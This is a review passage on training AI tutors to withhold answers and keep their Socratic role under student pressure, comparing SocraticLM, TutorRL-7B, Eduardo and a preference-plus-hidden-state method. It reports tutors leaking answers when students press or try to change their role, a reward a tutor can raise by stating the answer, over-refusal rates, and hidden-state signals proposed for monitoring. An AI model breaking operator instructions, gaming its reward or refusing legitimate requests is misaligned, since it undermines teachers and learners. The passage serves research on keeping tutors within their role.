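Software can apply a rule for students who are stuck as reliably as it applies a ban. For example, it could raise the permitted level of help by one after two different failed attempts at a step, and alert a teacher if the student is still stuck at the highest level. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026) includes a similar last resort. When no reply to a student's request is permissible, the student gets either an approved standard response or a referral to the educator.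 Students might enter random answers to unlock more help, so the software should count only attempts that engage with the step. The scripted students in a test should include one who enters random answers and an honest one who needs the extra help to continue.

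## Training a tutor to hold its role

Reminders and checks don't change the model itself, so it still tends to explain when they fail. Training can change that tendency. If tutoring instructions erode because the model returns to its default behaviour, training it to ask questions by default should reduce the erosion. Some trained tutors break their instructions less often than prompted ones, but others just break them later, and no study has measured how likely trained tutors are to break them at each turn of a long session.

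### Tutors trained on examples

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the replies in a set of example conversations. SocraticLM is a model fine-tuned this way on about 35,000 maths tutoring dialogues. When Zhao and colleagues pressured it with messages from their fixed lists, it leaked the answer in 64% of conversations, after about 2.4 turns on average. In the maths test by Shao and colleagues, it broke its instructions in 89% of conversations, after an average of 2.43 turns.

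These breaches came too early to suggest erosion. If the risk of a breach were the same at every turn, an 89% breach rate over 16 turns would put the average first breach at turn 5.8. SocraticLM mostly failed at the outset, so its training had given it little restraint that could erode.

Training a model on human teaching didn't solve the problem either. In response to Zhao and colleagues' fixed messages, a model fine-tuned on MathDial, a collection of conversations between teachers and simulated students, leaked the answer in 67% of conversations, after 5.9 turns on average.

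### A tutor trained on its own conversations

In reinforcement learning, the tutor writes its own replies and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on complete conversations with a simulated student. Each conversation earned the reward

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

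After the conversation, the student attempts the problem several times, and r_sol is the share of correct attempts. The value of r_ped is 1 if the judge models accept the tutoring every time they assess it. Otherwise it is 0, and the reward falls by λ. If λ is 0.75 and the student solves the problem in 80% of attempts, the tutor earns 0.8 if the judges accept its tutoring and 0.05 if they reject it for giving the solution away.

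Training penalizes a leak in the last reply as much as one in the first, which should encourage the tutor to withhold the solution throughout the conversation. But the student in these conversations was trying to solve the problem, so the tutor had little practice at resisting demands for the answer. On new problems with the same kind of student, the version trained with λ = 0.75 leaked the solution in 10.6% of conversations, compared with 29.3% for the original model.

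Zhao and colleagues tested the trained tutor, TutorRL-7B, with students who wanted the answer:

| Simulated student | Leakage, original model | Leakage, TutorRL-7B | Average turn of leak, original | Average turn of leak, TutorRL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 14% | 17% | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 25% | 29% | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Prompted, with messages checked | 48% | 53% | 7.0 | 8.4 |
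| Messages written in advance by a model | 65% | 61% | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Messages written in advance by people | 75% | 75% | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuned to get the answer | 82% | 83% | 6.3 | 8.7 |

Training delayed the leaks but hardly changed how many there were. Because the totals were similar, the later averages do reflect a delay here. TutorRL-7B leaked less at first, so to end up with about as many leaks, it must have had a higher risk than the original model at some later point. Its trained restraint may have eroded. Its risk may instead have been fairly steady and looked high only by comparison, if the original model had already leaked the answers it was most likely to give away.

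### Why two studies disagree about the same tutor

Shao and colleagues report a breach rate of 42% for TutorRL-7B in maths, far below the 75% leakage with human-written messages. Their broader definition of a breach can't explain the gap, because it should give a higher rate. The kind of pressure can't explain it either, because both studies tested direct requests, and Zhao and colleagues found 80% leakage with those.

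A more likely reason is how each study simulated the student. TutorRL-7B's leakage ranged from 17% to 83% depending on the student, and 42% is well within that range. Shao and colleagues used a prompted model as the student, and such students often obtained fewer leaks than fixed messages did. They also stopped after 16 turns, while Zhao and colleagues may have allowed more. The studies also used different problems and judge models.

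The studies also compare TutorRL-7B with different models. Shao and colleagues' prompted tutor with a 68% breach rate was Qwen3-8B, a newer model than the one TutorRL-7B was built on, so the gap between 68% and 42% doesn't measure the effect of training. Zhao and colleagues compared TutorRL-7B with the original model, so their finding of little or no reduction is better evidence about the effect of training.

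Results for TutorRL-7B vary widely between tests, even when students don't press for the answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), it gave the solution away in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for its original model. These conversations could run to 22 turns, up from 16 in the earlier test, and the judge also counted help that left only trivial work as giving the solution away. Since the original model's rate rose from 29% in the earlier test to 93% in this one, the change of test must account for most of the difference.

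### A reward that telling the answer doesn't raise

Macina and colleagues trace part of TutorRL-7B's weakness to its reward. The student is retested on the same problem and can still see the tutor's messages, so a tutor can raise r_sol by stating the answer. The penalty then has to outweigh that gain.

Their own tutors, called Eduardo, receive a reward when the student improves on a new, similar problem. During that test, the student can see its own earlier messages but not the tutor's. A conversation gets a fixed penalty if any of the tutor's messages contains something false or gives away the solution.

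This penalty was essential for reducing how often the tutor gave away the solution. Without the two conditions, the 4-billion-parameter tutor did so in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with them, and the student's measured improvement was almost the same. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but without the penalty it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it.

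The benefit of training depended on the starting model. A 14-billion-parameter model handed over the solution in 98% of conversations before training and 32% after, while a newer 27-billion-parameter model did so in 9% both before and after. An operator may therefore gain more from choosing a better model than from training a weaker one.

Macina and colleagues say that training placed the teaching behaviour in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They compared a plain prompt with one that described the scoring criteria. The detailed prompt greatly changed the original 27-billion-parameter model's mix of teaching moves but had much less effect on Eduardo's. This is encouraging for long sessions, because behaviour that depends less on a prompt should suffer less if the prompt loses influence. However, the detailed prompt still raised Eduardo's score for avoiding excessive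 help from 0.76 to 0.86 out of 1.

The results cover whole conversations, so they don't show whether Eduardo became less restrained towards the end. Each training conversation also covered only one problem, so a tutor trained this way gets no practice at keeping to its role through a second or third. Eduardo stopped asking students to work independently, which Macina and colleagues attribute to a reward that didn't cover the later problems where independence would help.

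### How Shao and colleagues train against failure

Shao and colleagues included student pressure in the training data. They started with 500 good tutoring dialogues in five subjects. For each dialogue, a language model wrote five conversations, one for each of the study's five failure types, in which a student pressured the tutor and the tutor failed at a turn fixed in advance. The researchers then paired good and failed tutor replies to the same conversation history. This gave 7,022 pairs, of which 4,212 were for training.

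Training has two stages. The warm-up is supervised fine-tuning on the good replies, which minimises

L_SFT = −(1/N) × Σ log π_θ(yₙ⁺ | xₙ)

N is the number of examples, xₙ is the conversation so far in example n, and yₙ⁺ is the good reply. π_θ(yₙ⁺ | xₙ) is the probability that the model being trained, with weights θ, assigns to that reply. The loss falls as good replies become more probable. The researchers then save a fixed copy of the model, π_ref, as a reference.

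The main stage adds preference training, which uses the failed reply yₙ⁻ as well. The model's progress on a pair is

Δₙ = log[π_θ(yₙ⁺ | xₙ) / π_ref(yₙ⁺ | xₙ)] − log[π_θ(yₙ⁻ | xₙ) / π_ref(yₙ⁻ | xₙ)]

This is zero at the start and grows as the model favours the good reply more strongly than the reference does. The loss is

L_TDPO = −(1/N) × Σ wₙ × log σ(β × Δₙ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and β, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to Δₙ. The weight of each pair is

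wₙ = 1 + [t ≥ τ] + (T − τ + 1) / T

Here t is the turn the pair comes from, τ is the turn at which the tutor fails and T is the length of the dialogue. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In a 10-turn dialogue with a failure at turn 4, pairs from before the failure have a weight of 1.7 and the pair at the failure has 2.7. Earlier failures get more weight because they spoil more of the conversation.

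The last part of the method acts on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. For every reply, the researchers average these over the reply's tokens and scale the result to length 1, giving H⁺ for a good reply and H⁻ for a failed one. At layer l, the direction from good to failed replies is

v_l = μ_l⁻ − μ_l⁺

where μ_l⁺ and μ_l⁻ are the reference model's averages over all good and all failed replies. After scaling v_l to length 1 as well, written v̂_l, the separation between the two replies in a pair is

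p_θ,n,l = (H⁻_θ,n,l − H⁺_θ,n,l) · v̂_l

The dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The reference model's separation, p_ref,n,l, uses the same formula, with negative values set to zero. The loss penalises the trained model only if its separation is smaller than the reference model's:

L_MP = (1/N) × Σₙ (wₙ / |L|) × Σ_l max(0, p_ref,n,l − p_θ,n,l)²

L is the set of chosen layers and |L| is their number. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers chose layers 20 to 23, where good and failed replies differed most. The full objective is

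L_total = L_SFT + 0.4 × L_TDPO + 0.6 × L_MP

In most of the pairs, the "failed" reply may actually be good. Each of the 2,500 failed conversations can supply only one pair at its failure turn, so at least 64% of the 7,022 pairs come from earlier turns. The model that wrote those conversations had instructions to make every tutor reply before the failure a strong Socratic one. Training could therefore be teaching the tutor to prefer the style of one set of dialogues to that of the other.

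### Fewer breaches, but mostly in the first half

With direct requests in maths, the trained Qwen3-8B broke its instructions in 32 of 100 conversations, compared with 68 for the prompted version. The average first breach came at turn 9.38. The tutor over-refused in 2% of conversations, turning down a legitimate request or giving no useful guidance. Software that checked each draft and requested a new one after a failure did worse, with a breach rate of 45% and an over-refusal rate of 10%.

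The improvement was smaller for other kinds of pressure. Breach rates fell from 36% to 28% when students pretended to understand, from 33% to 24% when they applied emotional pressure, and from 34% to 24% when they tried to change the tutor's role. With 100 problems for each kind, any one of these differences could be due to chance.

The later average first breach suggests that the trained tutor's restraint weakened over the conversation, although it could be mistaken for evidence that training makes restraint last. If the tutor's risk of a breach were the same at every turn, a breach rate of 32% would give an average first breach at turn 8.0. In all five subjects the average was later than a steady risk predicts, so more of the risk must have fallen in the later turns.

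The published figures allow a rough estimate of when the risk fell. The table combines the five subjects (500 problems in total) and assumes that the risk is constant within each half of a 16-turn conversation.

| Tutor | Breach rate | Average first-breach turn | Estimated risk per turn, turns 1–8 | Estimated risk per turn, turns 9–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 66% | 6.8 | 7.1% | 6.1% |
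| TutorRL-7B | 37% | 7.6 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by Shao and colleagues | 29% | 9.7 | 1.3% | 2.9% |

Training cut Qwen3-8B's risk by about four-fifths in the first half of the conversation and by about half in the second. The trained model had an advantage over TutorRL-7B only in the first eight turns. It had a lower risk than the prompted tutor throughout, but its risk roughly doubled from the first half to the second.

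The increase could come from the student's escalating requests rather than from erosion. The weaker tutors may also look better in later turns because their hardest conversations had already ended.

### What each part of the training adds

Shao and colleagues tested versions of their method on 200 separate problems:

| Training | Breach rate | Average first-breach turn | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
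| Warm-up objective only | 47.0% | 2.23 | 26.5% |
| With unweighted preference training | 40.5% | 3.70 | 18.0% |
| With weighted preference training | 37.5% | 4.32 | 14.5% |
| With the hidden-state loss, no preference training | 39.0% | 5.51 | 11.5% |
| Full method | 36.0% | 7.82 | 6.0% |

Adding the hidden-state loss to weighted preference training lowered the breach rate by only 1.5 points, or three conversations. It more clearly delayed breaches and reduced over-refusal. The weighting accounts for another three points, which could also be chance. An operator who mainly wants fewer breaches might get most of the reduction from ordinary preference training, which is simpler.

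The full method is also sensitive to its settings. The researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Adding them to every layer gave a breach rate of 70.5%, worse than the warm-up objective alone. Halving the size of the added weights gave 48.5%, and doubling it gave 51.0%. Using the original model as the reference instead of the copy saved after the warm-up gave 59.5%.

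The researchers chose their settings by the breach rate on these same problems, which favours the chosen version. The result held up on the 500 new problems, so it wasn't only a lucky choice for one set. But they report a single random seed, and another team might need to repeat the search for its own model. Four other open-weight models, each with its own chosen settings, had breach rates of 36% to 44% in the final test. Shao and colleagues give no results for those models with prompting alone, so the gain from training them is unknown.

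### Whether hidden states shift before a breach

Shao and colleagues also claim that a tutor's hidden states move towards failure before its replies do. If so, software could watch for the shift and step in before the student saw a bad reply. They measure the shift as

D = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is the distance from a reply's hidden state to the average for good replies and d⁻ is the distance to the average for failed ones. A negative D means that the reply is closer to the good replies. In the middle layers, D was highest at the failure turn and already raised at the tutor's previous reply.

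The high value at the failure turn comes too late to be a warning, because the hidden state is averaged over the tokens of a reply that already lectures or states the answer. Only the previous reply could provide an early signal.

In the main analysis, however, another model wrote the conversations, with a student who pressed the tutor from the first message and a tutor that failed at a fixed turn. Qwen3-8B only processed the text, so it was not about to fail itself. A shift before the failure could reflect the student's pressure, the writing style of the failed conversations or early hints of the planned failure. Many of the replies used to calculate the "failed" average also came from before the failure, so that average may partly represent a good tutor under pressure.

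The researchers also examined test conversations in which tutors wrote their own replies. The hidden states again moved towards the average for failed conversations before the breach, and they moved less after the full training. This is better evidence because the tutors produced these failures themselves. But the researchers don't report a comparison with conversations in which the student was equally insistent and the tutor held its role. Without that comparison, the shift could just reflect the student's insistence. The smaller shift after training doesn't rule this out, since the training directly controls hidden states in those layers.

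A tester could compare conversations at the same turn, with the same problem and student message, and check whether D was higher in those where the next reply broke the instruction. If it was, D would be useful as a warning. To find out whether the shift causes breaches, the tester could move the hidden states along v̂_l during a conversation with a cooperative student and see whether the tutor reveals more of the answer.

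### Cooperative students, closed models and learning

Shao and colleagues tested only students who pressed the tutor, so their results can't show whether training prevents the slower change that may occur when a student cooperates.

Tests with cooperative students have mostly been short. In *TACT*, Yang and colleagues trained an English tutor and reduced leaks and excessive help from 34.6% of replies to 2.6%, but the benchmark tested only single replies. Fifty learners also held short conversations with the tutor, sending at least five messages each, and rated it 5.54 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for the same model before training. They rated it after each conversation, so the scores can't show a change during the conversation.

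To test persistence directly, a tester could run the original and trained models through 40 rounds with a cooperative student, each with and without its tutoring instruction. If the trained model stayed restrained at round 40 without the instruction, the restraint would come from its new default behavior. If it needed the instruction to stay restrained, the restraint would still depend on the prompt.

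Shao and colleagues' method requires access to a model's weights and hidden states, so operators can't use it on closed commercial models. They also didn't measure learning, and a low leakage rate is a poor substitute. In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked the solution in only 0.9% of conversations, but its simulated students' success rate rose by just 4.3 percentage points, compared with 25.3 for the tutor trained with λ = 0.75. The simulated students were retested with the conversation still in view, so even the larger gain may not reflect learning. Testing whether lasting restraint helps people learn would require a trial in which real students used the trained tutor for full sessions and later took an exam without it.
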